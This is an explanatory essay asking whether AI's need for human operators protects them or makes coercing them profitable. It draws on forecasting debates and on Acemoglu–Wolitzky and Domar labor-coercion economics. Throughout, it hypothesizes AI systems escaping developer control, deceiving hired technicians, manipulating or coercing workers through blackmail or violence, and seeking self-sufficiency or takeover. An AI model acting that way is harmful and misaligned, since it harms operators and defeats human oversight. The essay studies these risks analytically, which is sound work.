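# AI dependence on human operators: when coercion would pay better than partnership

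## Why needing people might protect them, and why it might not

AI systems run on specialized chips in data centers, and they depend on people to make the chips, put up the buildings, generate the electricity and replace whatever breaks. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that a capable AI system might pursue aims that conflict with what people want. Some writers find AI's dependence on people reassuring. They reason that an AI that cannot run without people has to keep them alive and probably has to treat them as partners. Others disagree, noting that rulers and employers have often needed people badly and forced them to work anyway.

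The dispute is over whether an AI system with aims of its own, or a person with bad aims who commands one, would get the necessary work done more cheaply by force or fraud than on honest terms. Studying this does not require predicting that any AI system will try either. The question matters most to operators, meaning anyone whose work keeps running the power, chips, machines or networks that an AI system needs, such as grid engineers, chip factory technicians and miners.

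### What AI systems still need people for

A good way to list the work AI systems need from people is to imagine that work gone. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasters. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it controls enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without any human labor. Cotra's test is whether the AIs would go on making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died.

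In late 2026, AI systems would not keep running without people to operate the power plants and maintain the buildings that house the chips. As Cotra sets out, adding capacity also requires people to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centers and power sources. Replacing old hardware requires much of the same work. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-run effects of AI, estimates that a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models) lasts about five to seven years.

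The list also includes humbler jobs. In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee mention climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, squeezing through crawl spaces to connect it, repairing chip-making machines on the night shift, and doing the step at a particular mine in Chile that the machinery cannot do.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures how much a sector needs people by asking how far its output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. For every major sector, the answer is still 100%. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle without farm workers. Without machines, yields would also drop by well over 90%, so people and machines can both be close to indispensable at once. Cotra uses the term *adequacy* for the point when machines can first keep a sector running without people, even if poorly.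 She treats the production of AI itself, from chip factories to power plants, as a sector with its own date for reaching adequacy.

Nobody knows how many operators that comes to. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain the present AI population, and Lee did not dispute it. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain and track the number as it shrinks.

### How long the need may last

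Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and she wrote in January 2026 that it might arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does.

Much of the gap comes from disagreement over whether software or hardware is holding robots back. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra suspects that these are of little use mainly because software cannot yet control them well, a problem that progress in AI would fix. Lee emphasizes the hardware. A human hand has dense touch sensing and fine control of force, and a human body works for decades while healing its own injuries. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week is a bad buy, however good its software. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* similarly criticizes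 forecasts in which a superintelligent AI simply "solves robotics", with no explanation of what needed solving. Cotra and Lee also disagree about how fast AI could learn the unwritten know-how of chip-factory staff.

Lee's favorite precedent for slow robot deployment is the sidewalk delivery robot. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose robots worked well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though, as far as he could tell, they needed no further technical breakthrough. He would allow 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot that can do what a person does and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. The precedent is weaker than it looks, as the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, hinted. Delivering lunch earns thin margins, whereas AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese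 chip manufacturer, and would pay a great deal for more. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make a chip factory much faster. Cotra leaves open the possibility that a superintelligent system could do without humanoid robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines.

The difference between the ten-year and fifty-year forecasts matters less for the treatment of operators than it first seems. Under both, people remain necessary for some years, and there is a period when fewer and fewer of them are needed. Cotra expects that during this period robots will be working throughout the AI industry and no one will be sure how replaceable the last human workers are. She also distinguishes what AI could do from what people let it do. An AI system able to run power plants would still depend on people if people kept running them, although she expects companies to close that gap within a couple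 of years.

Cotra suggested to Lee that, before AIs are fully self-sufficient, a thousand people might be able to keep an AI population going through unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Millions of robots would do most of the work, and the people would do the remaining tasks. Lee accepted the idea but rejected the number. He thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people, because the leftover tasks are scattered across the world and each needs someone on site. He added that he did not think people would put up with it, or hoped they wouldn't. He gave no reason why they could refuse, though whether being needed protects people depends on whether they can.

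Others have described the same arrangement. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, places a phase of "AI-directed human labour" before the robot factories, because this phase requires better AI but no better machines. Manual workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI systems advise them as they work. Many office workers join them because they can no longer earn a living by thinking. Forethought estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold, roughly doubling from better individual work, tripling from better-run firms, and doubling again from the extra workers. Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone.

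In such a phase, AI would need many people for physical work but much less human skill. An employer can replace a manual worker more easily than the one technician who knows why a certain machine keeps failing. So we can infer little about the strength of any one person's position from how many people an AI system needs.

### The argument from dependence

Heninger's essay, *A TAI Which Kills All Humans Might Also Doom Itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), responds to a scenario from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hostile AI wins by killing everyone on Earth in the same second. Heninger replies that the AI would also destroy itself. The grid would fail, no one would make spare parts or new chips, and much of the knowledge of how to make them would have died with the engineers.

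The AI might be able to learn to do the work itself, he says, but it would have to practice first or risk its future on untested skills, and people would notice an AI practicing semiconductor manufacture far more easily than they would notice it hiding its motives. He acknowledges assuming that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about surviving. An AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

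That gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, makes a broader claim about how the powerful treat people. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that life "can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free people with property made those states rich. Even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. Duvenaud would be more afraid of a human government that no longer needed people than of a machine government that still could not do without them in some important roles.

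Join Heninger's point to Duvenaud's and a stronger argument suggests itself, one that neither of them quite makes:

1. An AI system with long-term aims needs operators, because it stops running without their work.
2. Operators can withhold their work.
3. Therefore the AI must offer operators terms that they would freely accept.

Needing someone's labor does not mean needing their consent, so the conclusion does not follow. Operators can withhold work in the sense that nobody else moves their arms, but so can a prisoner on a road gang, who keeps working because he is unwilling to accept the punishment for stopping. The argument also needs the premise that the AI has no easier way of getting the work than a fair offer, and dependence alone does not establish that. Cotra says as much in passing, writing that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into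 building what the systems need, and that they might securely control the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

Duvenaud's claim still holds because it is modest. "Only so bad" means there is a limit to how badly people fare, and the North Korean farmer shows how low that limit can be. One of his historical examples also supports only a modest claim. He credits Allan Dafoe with the explanation that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets were beating knights and ill-armed peasants, and musket armies needed soldiers with some schooling. The state's need brought ordinary Prussians something of value, but Prussia also conscripted them.

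Even if the argument worked, it could protect only people with leverage, and a job gives its holder leverage only if someone powerful would miss the work. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, asks what would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike, and answers that nothing would. Operators do have leverage. So, to some extent, do the people who feed and treat them and teach their children, since Lee is surely right that the supply chain extends far beyond the chip factory. But tens of millions of operators and everyone who supports them might not include all of humanity.

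The best defense of the argument is that force is expensive, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the support for it. States have relied on their citizens for labor, taxes and military service. They collect those taxes and keep order mostly through voluntary compliance, because constant coercion would cost too much. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or let the government fall. The argument's missing premise is then that force costs more than consent, which may not stay true. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance wider and more accurate and to replace soldiers with autonomous military units, both of which would make force cheaper.

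Heninger anticipates the objection that an AI could enslave the people with the relevant skills, or persuade them perfectly, until it had learned those skills itself. He answers, without elaborating, that it could if it got all of the relevant people to cooperate, but that this seems much harder than winning over a small or less widely scattered group.

The point is fair for the present, when the operators number in the tens of millions and live under many governments, but it weakens as the number falls. Cotra observes that once AI systems need only thousands of people, or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors starts to matter a great deal. Heninger's condition is also stricter than it has to be. Most operators already work for a wage and would continue to, so an AI would need to force or deceive only those who would otherwise stop. One reader of the essay on the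 forum LessWrong thought that the easiest route to self-sufficiency for a greedy AI would keep some people around, possibly for generations, and imagined implants to control them. Another thought that an AI clever enough to see its own dependence might bargain, but that a strong enough one would get more or less whatever it wanted. Neither offered evidence, but if the second reader is right, bargaining could still leave people with very little.

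### Partnership, coercion and manipulation

"Partner" and "slave" leave out most of the ways people come to work for others. In a *partnership*, both sides know the terms, share the gains, and can refuse the arrangement without punishment. *Coercion* is the use of force, or the threat of it, to make someone accept work or terms they would otherwise reject. *Manipulation* is getting work out of someone by planting false beliefs or exploiting weaknesses, instead of using threats or offering honest terms. Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions.

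Suppose a government conscripts the staff of a power plant during an emergency. They keep their wages, perhaps with a bonus, but anyone who walks out goes to prison. An engineer who would otherwise have left is coerced, whatever the pay. Her colleague who would have stayed anyway is not, strictly speaking, coerced, because the threat does not change what he does. But he is not in a partnership either, because he could not have refused without punishment. Some arrangements are therefore neither coercion nor partnership for the people in them, who can go years without noticing. Calling the conscription coercive also does not settle whether it was wrong, since a government may have excellent reasons to keep the power on by force.

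A worker who accepts a wage after losing every alternative may have been coerced, even if nobody threatens her when she signs. It depends on how she lost her *outside option*, the economists' term for what she would get by leaving or refusing. If the employer seized her land, or had the police turn back anyone who tried to leave town, the arrangement is coercive however fair the contract looks, because force made her accept terms she would have rejected. If a drought or a cheaper competitor ruined her, she faces a hard bargain but no coercion. The arrangement may even meet the definition of partnership, which will strike many people as too generous. The distinction matters for AI because machines can close off alternatives without violence. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and unions to lose leverage simply because AI substitutes exist. An operator might then accept poor terms from an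 employer who had never threatened anybody.

Finally, suppose a technician earns twice the going rate for maintaining a data center. She believes it serves a chain of hospitals, but it actually serves an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. She benefits from the job and can quit whenever she likes, but it is not a partnership, because she does not know whom she is working for. Whether it is manipulation depends on whether she would have turned the job down if she had known the truth, since otherwise the lie made no difference. High pay does not settle that question, and it may make things worse, because a satisfied worker has little reason to ask questions.

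The people with cameras and earpieces could be partners, forced laborers or dupes, depending on whether they are free to leave, what they get for the work, and whether they know who is talking to them.

### Who would do the coercing

The term "the AI" also leaves unclear who would coerce the operators. A single AI system, or many copies acting as one, would face the full difficulty Heninger describes, because it would have to reach people in many countries and would begin with no police, no prisons and no way to act physically. If it did gain control, though, operators would have no rival employer to flee to.

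If many competing AI agents each needed human operators, they might outbid one another for them, which would improve the operators' terms. An agent that tried force would have to stop its workers from leaving for a better offer elsewhere, unless the agents had agreed not to poach.

The remaining possibility is that people or states use AI as their instrument. They would start with the most power to coerce, because they already have courts, borders and armed men. Human and AI rulers would differ in this respect, though Duvenaud thinks it hardly matters which is in charge so long as the state's incentives match its citizens' interests. A government with good surveillance and autonomous weapons might need its grid engineers as much as ever but far fewer police officers and soldiers, whose possible refusal to obey has always restrained it. The engineers would then be easier to force. The historical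 evidence on forced labor also fits this possibility best, because every coercer in the record was human. It applies to an AI system acting alone only by analogy.

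## How threats take the place of wages: the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model

The argument from dependence requires that force be less profitable than consent. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers one way to examine whether it is. In its mathematical model, an employer can pay a worker, threaten her, or do both, and picks the most profitable mix. The model was built to explain slavery, serfdom and the forced labor that persists today, not the behavior of machines. But its employer is neither cruel nor scrupulous and uses force only when it is profitable, which is roughly what people fear from a capable AI system whose aims leave out human welfare.

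### The employer's offer

Chance brings one employer together with one worker. The worker can attempt a task that either succeeds or fails. Success yields x units of output at a price of P each, so it is worth Px to the employer, and failure yields nothing. Events then run in this order:

1. The employer chooses its coercive capacity, g, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "guns". Capacity costs ηχ(g). The function χ (chi) describes how the cost climbs, with each extra unit dearer than the last, and η (eta) scales the whole bill up or down. Laws, institutions and technology set η.
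2. At the same moment the employer offers a contract, with a wage w if the task succeeds and a punishment p if it fails.
3. The worker accepts or refuses. Refusing leaves her with ū − g, where ū is what her life elsewhere is worth to her and g is the harm the employer does her on the way out.
4. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, a, lies between 0 and 1 and is also the probability that the task succeeds. It costs her c(a).

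Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "guns" to mean anything that makes refusal worse for the worker, including guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favor employers, strikebreakers and paramilitaries.

Workers suffer the punishment p whenever they take the job and fail at the task, while g would fall on a worker who refused the job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky measure coercion by g, because only g makes refusing worse. Nobody in the model ever suffers g, since the worker sees the threat and accepts, but the employer still has to pay for the capacity to inflict it, or the threat would not be credible.

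Two constraints limit what the employer can get away with. The participation constraint requires that accepting be at least as good for the worker as refusing:

aw − (1 − a)p − c(a) ≥ ū − g

The left side is her expected payoff from the job. She earns w with probability a, suffers p with probability 1 − a, and bears the cost of her effort either way.

The incentive constraint exists because the employer sees whether the task succeeded but not how hard she tried. It cannot order a level of effort, so it has to make that level her own best choice. Success brings her w and spares her p, and she will work harder until a little more effort costs her as much as the better chance of success is worth:

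w + p = c′(a)

Here c′(a) is the cost to her of a little more effort when she is already exerting a. A bigger wage and a harsher punishment motivate her equally. The employer could also pay her for failure or punish her for success, but would never gain from either.

### What a threat is worth

A profit-seeking employer pushes the worker down to the point where accepting is only just as good as refusing, so the participation constraint holds as an equality. Replacing p with c′(a) − w and solving for the wage gives:

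w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g

Look at the last term. For any given level of effort, each unit of threat takes exactly one unit off the wage for success. The employer's expected profit is a(Px − w) − ηχ(g), and putting in the wage gives the expression it tries to make as large as possible:

Pxa − a(1 − a)c′(a) − ac(a) − aū + ag − ηχ(g)

Only the final two terms involve g. The term ag is the saving in wages, and ηχ(g) is the cost of being able to make the threat. The employer keeps adding capacity until one more unit costs as much as it saves:

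ηχ′(g) = a

This condition explains why effort and coercion rise together. The employer pays the wage only when the task succeeds, so the average saving from a threat that cuts the wage by one unit depends on how often the worker succeeds. The threat saves half a unit if she succeeds half the time and nine-tenths if she succeeds nine times in ten. An employer who wants hard work expects to pay the wage often and so gains more from threats. Because threats reduce the wage for each success, they also lead the employer to want more successes and to set the contract to draw out more effort.

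The result was not obvious, because a hard worker might seem to need less coercion. Acemoglu (2025) remarks in *Labor Coercion*, a set of lecture slides, that one could have argued for either answer beforehand.

### An example in numbers

Suppose that effort costs the worker c(a) = −ln(1 − a), where ln is the natural logarithm. The cost is small at first and grows without limit as success approaches certainty. Then (1 − a)c′(a) equals 1, so the wage is 1 − ln(1 − a) + ū − g. Let coercive capacity cost g²/2, with η = 1, so that the employer's rule becomes g = a. Let success be worth Px = 2.69 and the worker's life elsewhere be worth ū = 0. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons are meaningful.

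| Case | Effort a | Threat g | Wage for success | Punishment for failure | Employer's profit | Worker's utility | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats impossible | 0.50 | 0 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Threats possible | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.65 | −0.58 | 0.06 |
| As above, but ū = 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.18 |
| As above, but ū = 0 and Px = 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 0.83 | −0.62 | 0.21 |
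| As above, but Px = 2.69 and η = 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 2.17 | 0.84 | −1.32 | −0.48 |

In the first two rows, the employer's profit rises by 0.15 once it can threaten, and the worker loses 0.58, about four times as much. She works harder for a lower wage and faces a much worse punishment if she fails.

Most of the employer's gain comes from paying less. If it kept effort at 0.50 and bought a threat of 0.50, it would save 0.25 in expected wages and spend 0.125 on capacity. That net gain of 0.125 is about five-sixths of the extra profit, and the rest comes from the additional effort.

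Punishment accounts for most of the lost value. The expected value of the output less the cost of effort rises slightly, from 0.65 to 0.69. But the employer now spends 0.17 on coercive capacity, and punishments for failure, which benefit nobody, destroy 0.46 on average, up from 0.15.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker. Even ignoring the cost of the guns, a threat of g gains the employer ag but lowers the worker's welfare by g, and a is always less than 1. The employer has no reason to care that the worker loses more than it gains. In principle, the worker could pay the employer between 0.15 and 0.58 to give up its threats, and both would be better off. But in the model she has no money, and even if she did, nothing would stop the employer from taking it and threatening her anyway.

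### When coercion rises and falls

Raising the value of the work makes the employer more coercive. When Px rises from 2.69 to 3, g rises from 0.58 to 0.62 and the wage rises from 1.29 to 1.35, yet the worker ends up slightly worse off. So decent pay is poor evidence that labor is free. Acemoglu and Wolitzky connect this with findings by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman and by the International Labour Organization that coerced laborers often earn nearly as much as comparable free workers.

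Fogel and Engerman also found that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and argued that slavery may have been economically efficient. The model allows another explanation, in which slaves produced a lot because threats extracted a lot of effort, while the system as a whole still destroyed welfare. Acemoglu notes that Fogel and Engerman's data was not always good, so the model may explain their finding, but the finding does little to confirm the model.

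It also follows that a coerced worker is better off with an unproductive master. Trade in slaves moves people to the employers who can get the most out of them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this trade leaves the slaves worse off, even if nobody new is enslaved, as long as the price of output does not change.

The most surprising of these results is that an employer threatens a worker less when she has better alternatives. Such a worker is expensive to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort from her. She then succeeds less often, the employer pays out less often, and each unit of threat saves less. In the example, raising ū from 0 to 0.2 lowers g only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. The worker's utility rises by 0.23, of which 0.2 comes directly from the better alternative and 0.03 from the reduced threat.

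Cheaper force has a larger effect here. Halving η more than doubles g and cuts the wage by about two-fifths. It also raises effort to 0.66, above the 0.63 that maximizes the value of the work minus the strain of doing it. The joint total is now negative, so the two of them together would be better off without the work.

Coercion is profitable in all these cases partly because Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the first small amount of it costs almost nothing. Under that assumption, an employer always uses some coercion, however good the workers' alternatives are. We therefore can't use the basic model to test whether force is more profitable than fair pay, because the assumption already implies that it is.

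An extension in the same paper, more useful for that purpose, adds a fixed cost, κ (kappa), which the employer pays if it uses any coercion. This might be the price of a slave or the cost of breaking a law. The employer then uses either no coercion or the full amount. In the example, full coercion adds 0.15 to profit, so an employer facing a fixed cost above 0.15 would rely on wages alone. The threshold falls to 0.13 when ū is 0.2 and rises to 0.17 when Px is 3, so the conditions that make coercion harsher also make it more likely.

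### Chwe's whip

Two decades earlier, Michael Chwe's *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990) modeled pain as a way of getting work out of people. In the model, an employer can hurt a worker who performs badly but cannot change what she would get by refusing the job. Chwe shows that threatening pain can be rational, and that employers inflict it on workers with bad alternatives. He uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child laborers but not adults.

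The first row of the table comes close to Chwe's case, although his workers also dislike risk and these do not. The worker there faces a punishment of 0.31 for failure, yet she is no worse off than if she had walked away. Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe that coercion in Chwe's model is typically efficient, because pain can make a worker more productive but never leaves her worse off than her alternatives would. They reach the opposite conclusion about coercion in their own model because the employer can leave her worse off than those alternatives would. They also point out that Chwe thought of forced labor as labor obtained by changing what the worker would get otherwise, but then assumed that the employer could not change it. Acemoglu objects that this leaves out the essential feature of coercion, a relationship that one side never freely entered.

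The objection is right about slavery, but the situation in Chwe's model could matter just as much to operators. An employer doesn't need guns if its workers are already desperate. If automation had eliminated all of a technician's other job options, she would have little reason to care that her employer was driving a hard bargain rather than coercing her.

In both models, the same people are most at risk. A research roundup at Good Authority, a political science site, likewise concludes that violence motivates people who have very bad options or who are easy to control, such as children. Blattman (2010), in *the economics of child soldiering*, summarizes his theory with Bernd Beber of why some armed groups recruit children. Able people know they have good alternatives and run away if anyone tries to coerce them.

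That theory is about rebel armies, whose recruits can go home if they slip away from camp, so it may not follow that grid engineers and chip-factory technicians are poor targets. An engineer's alternatives are other employers and the protection of the law, and a strong enough coercer could take both from her. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, skill protects a worker when it raises ū, but if it raises only x, it puts her at greater risk of coercion.

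### Putting an AI system in the employer's place

The employer in the model could be an AI system acting for itself, or a government or company using one. In this setting, the symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | With an AI employer |
|---|---|
| a | How reliably an operator keeps a substation, a cooling plant or a chip line working |
| Px | How much that work advances the aims of whoever commands the operator |
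| c(a) | Fatigue, danger, and dislike of the cause |
| w | Money, food, medicine, or anything else the operator values |
| p | What happens when the work goes wrong, such as a frozen bank account or a beating by a hired guard |
| g | What happens to someone who refuses or quits, such as blackmail, a blacklist or violence |
| ηχ(g) | The cost of surveillance, robots and human helpers, plus the risk that someone discovers the scheme and switches the system off |
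| ū | Life outside the arrangement, including rival employers, savings, and any state that can still protect people |

Dependence enters the table through Px. An AI system that stops running without its operators places a very high value on their work, and in the model a higher Px leads the employer to threaten workers more, with everything else equal. This is the opposite of what the argument from dependence predicts, but the effect has a limit. If the work in the example were worth 10 instead of 2.69, g would be 0.89, and it could never exceed 1 however valuable the work became. The cost of force sets that ceiling, so η matters more to operators than how much the AI needs them.

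A low η is also the most doubtful assumption. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that even a lone coercive employer relies on institutions that make coercion possible, and an AI system acting alone today has none. Its first threat might also do it the most harm, because one frightened technician could report it. The version of the model with a fixed cost therefore suits such a system better than the basic one, and the risk of exposure could easily make that cost high enough for honest wages to be the better choice. A government, with its police and courts, would face a much lower η.

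The model assumes that the employer cannot see effort directly, which fits a technician diagnosing an intermittent fault fairly well and a worker wearing a head-mounted camera less well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the employer could observe and dictate effort, the level of coercion would no longer depend on ū or Px.

Workers in the model have no wealth, which describes a slave or a serf much better than a chip engineer with a house and a pension. Savings let the engineer hold out longer without a job, which raises ū, but they also give a coercer something to take. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze the case where the employer can demand money from the worker, and with the example's numbers the threat rises from 0.58 to 1. An employer who can only cut wages gains from a threat only when the worker succeeds, but one who can also seize savings gains from it every time.

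In the basic model, punishment costs the employer nothing. That is implausible when the worker is the only person on site who can repair a lithography machine, because an employer that injures her loses the repairs. In one variant, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that their results hold with costly punishment as long as each additional unit costs no more than the last. With a scarce specialist, each additional unit would probably cost more. The model also gives failure a value of zero, so a resentful worker can do no worse than produce nothing, but a resentful operator at a power plant could do a great deal of damage.

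Employers in the model also meet workers by chance instead of competing for them, and they offer decent terms only to stop workers from running away. Most operators today can take a job with another firm, so the assumption would fit much better if a single AI system came to control the industry.

The model also gives the worker no chance to bargain, because the employer makes a single offer that she can only accept or refuse. Even in the first row of the table, where no one can threaten her for refusing, she gets only what she would have had elsewhere and the employer keeps the entire gain, which falls short of partnership. Without bargaining, the model also leaves out the way dependence is supposed to help operators, who could say that the AI will stop running without them and ask for a larger share.

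Letting them bargain would improve their terms only while the AI had no easy way to threaten them. Suppose the worker in the first row won half of the 0.50. The employer would keep 0.25 under the honest arrangement, and if it could still impose the second row's terms by force, it would gain 0.40 by switching to coercion instead of 0.15.

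## Scarce workers and ways out: the Domar hypothesis tested

The Domar hypothesis is that forced labor is more likely where labor is scarce, because free workers can then demand higher wages, which gives employers a reason to take away their freedom. Evsey Domar proposed it in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) to explain serfdom and slavery. Applied to an AI's human operators, it implies that the AI would gain more from coercing those who are harder to replace.

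The previous section applied the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model with the value of the work and the worker's alternatives taken as given. A shortage of workers changes both, and historians have argued for decades about which change matters more.

### Free land, free peasants and landowners who don't farm

Domar began with the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia. From the late 1400s Moscow spent much of its time at war with Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and at one point it reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms. Taxes could not support so many, so the government gave its military servants, the "servitors", land in return for service and expected them to live off the work of the peasants on it. But peasants were scarce and could leave. After Moscow began conquering the Volga valley in 1552, many moved there for the better soil and to escape high taxes, Tatar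 raids and the oppression of Ivan the Terrible. Landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. The government gradually restricted the peasants' right to move, and the peasantry, which had been free before 1550, had become serfs a hundred years later.

Suppose good land is so plentiful that any family can start a farm and grow ten sacks of grain a year. No family will work for a landowner for less than ten sacks, and since a hired family also grows ten, the landowner has nothing left after paying the wage. Now suppose the government gives all the land to the landowners. Families then have to work for one of them, but the landowners have more land than workers, so they outbid one another until the wage is close to ten sacks again. A landowner can live off the estate only once the families lose the right to leave. If they can survive on five sacks, he can then take the other five.

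Any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can therefore exist together, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers but no large class of landlords. Russia had free land and landlords, and its peasants lost their freedom. Where land has run short, landlords can live off rent from free tenants. Domar calls this rule the strong version of his hypothesis, because it ignores tools, livestock, skill and differences in soil. When these are taken into account, an owner with unusually good land can hire free workers at a profit, but he will be an exception.

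Domar himself pointed out a large gap in his hypothesis. Plentiful land makes landowners want serfdom, but they get it only if a government, or someone else able to use force, takes their side. He treated politics as external to the model and said he could not explain it without help from historians and political scientists. Free land is therefore not enough to produce serfdom. It isn't necessary either, since serfdom came to Russian Ukraine in the 1700s, when free land was no longer the reason. The model also can't be used to predict how a fall in population will affect peasants, because it makes them better off if they stay free but also makes landowners keener to enserf them.

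### When an owner would let his workers go

People used to assume that slavery would die out because free workers, being better motivated, produce more. Domar replied that the extra output does not settle the matter for the owner, who would have to start paying wages. Let Pf be what a free worker produces and Ps what a forced worker produces. Let Wf be the free worker's wage and Ws the cost of keeping the forced worker, including food, medical care and extra supervision. The owner frees his workers only if

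Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

An owner profits from freeing a forced worker only if the gain in output exceeds the extra labor cost. Suppose a forced worker produces 70 and costs 20 to keep, while a free worker produces 100. If free workers earn 60, freeing her adds 30 in output and 40 in labor costs, so the owner keeps her forced. If free workers earn 45, the extra cost is 25, so he frees her.

Output would rise by 30 in both cases, but in the first the owner refuses to free the worker because the worker would receive more than the whole gain. Scarcity affects this decision through the free wage, Wf, which rises from 45 to 60 mostly because workers are in short supply. An owner can therefore have good reason to keep forced workers when they would benefit most from being freed.

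Technical progress doesn't reliably help forced workers either. New machines may widen the gap in output between free and forced workers, but they also tend to raise free wages, and Domar saw no way to predict which would rise faster. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, made slavery much more profitable. Domar thought slavery was more certain to end in a poor society with a growing population, where workers "become free provided they stay poor." Free wages in such a society eventually fall to bare survival, so a free worker costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble.

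### After the Black Death

The obvious test of Domar's hypothesis is the plague that reached Europe in the 1340s. It killed a large part of the population, which made labor much scarcer relative to land. If scarce labor leads to serfdom, English landlords should have restored it. They tried half-heartedly and failed. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this.

Domar suggested two ways to reconcile his hypothesis with what happened in England after the plague. The first was political. The plague did not strike every estate equally, so landlords who had lost most of their peasants wanted the survivors free to move, while those who had lost few wanted them kept in place. Because the landlords were divided, they could not push the government into acting. The second was that English landowners had switched from crops to sheep, which need much land and few people. He gave up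 this idea after finding that legal exports of English wool had fallen from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

Other historians thought Domar had the relationship backwards. As *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) summarizes the debate, Michael Postan held that a scarcity of workers had freed the English peasants. With so many dead, a serf could find a vacant farm or a job in a town workshop, so a lord who wanted to keep him had to treat him better. Douglass North and Robert Thomas extended the argument to all of western Europe. Historians call this account neo-Malthusian because it explains the fortunes of peasants by the size of the population.

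The two camps also disagreed about the period before the plague. Domar cited the decline of serfdom in western Europe by 1300, when the population was dense, as evidence for his hypothesis. Postan thought that crowding in the 1100s and 1200s had made coercion in England worse because serfs had nowhere else to go.

Robert Brenner rejected both accounts in 1976. After the Black Death, labor became scarce across the continent, yet serfdom declined in some societies and intensified in others, most notably in eastern Europe, in what historians call the "second serfdom". He argued that one cause could not explain opposite results, so the explanation had to be class struggle, meaning how well lords and peasants could organize against each other. This is a serious objection to any attempt to predict how operators will be treated from their scarcity, but it shows only that scarcity does not decide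 the outcome by itself. Scarcity might still have had a definite effect in each place, with something else determining how strong it was, or which of two opposing effects prevailed.

### How one shortage can push both ways

Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that scarcity affects coercion in two opposing ways. When workers become scarce, employers produce less and the price of their output rises. Each success is then worth more, which in the model leads the employer to threaten harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labor demand effect, and it is a new form of Domar's intuition. But scarcity also raises what workers can earn away from coercive employers, for instance in a town. Workers with better alternatives face weaker threats, as the previous section explained. This is the outside option effect, which is close to Postan's view.

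Coercion depends on the gap between Px, the value of a success to the employer, and ū, the worker's outside option. A fall in the number of workers raises coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it raises outside options. To see both outcomes in the previous section's example, suppose a plague raises the value of a success from 2.69 to 3 in two countries, one with few towns and one with many.

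| Case | Px | ū | Threat g | Worker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 2.69 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| After it, with few towns | 3 | 0.1 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| After it, with many towns | 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The same shortage raises the threat in one country and lowers it in the other. In the second row, the worker faces a bigger threat than before but is slightly better off, because her alternatives have improved by more than the threat has grown. More coercion after a shortage therefore doesn't always leave the worker worse off, but the employer still takes part of what she would otherwise have gained from scarcity.

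A runaway's prospects depend partly on who else is out there, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky put this into a short formula:

ū = ū(L) − γG/(1 − γ)

L is the number of workers, and ū(L) is what a worker earns once she is free of coercive employers, which rises as L falls. G is the average level of coercion in the economy. γ (gamma) is the chance that a worker who runs away meets another coercer instead of a free employer. If she does, she has to run again and suffers another punishment for it. The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the expected number of further coercers she meets before she reaches a free employer. It is one when γ is 0.5 and nine when γ is 0.9.

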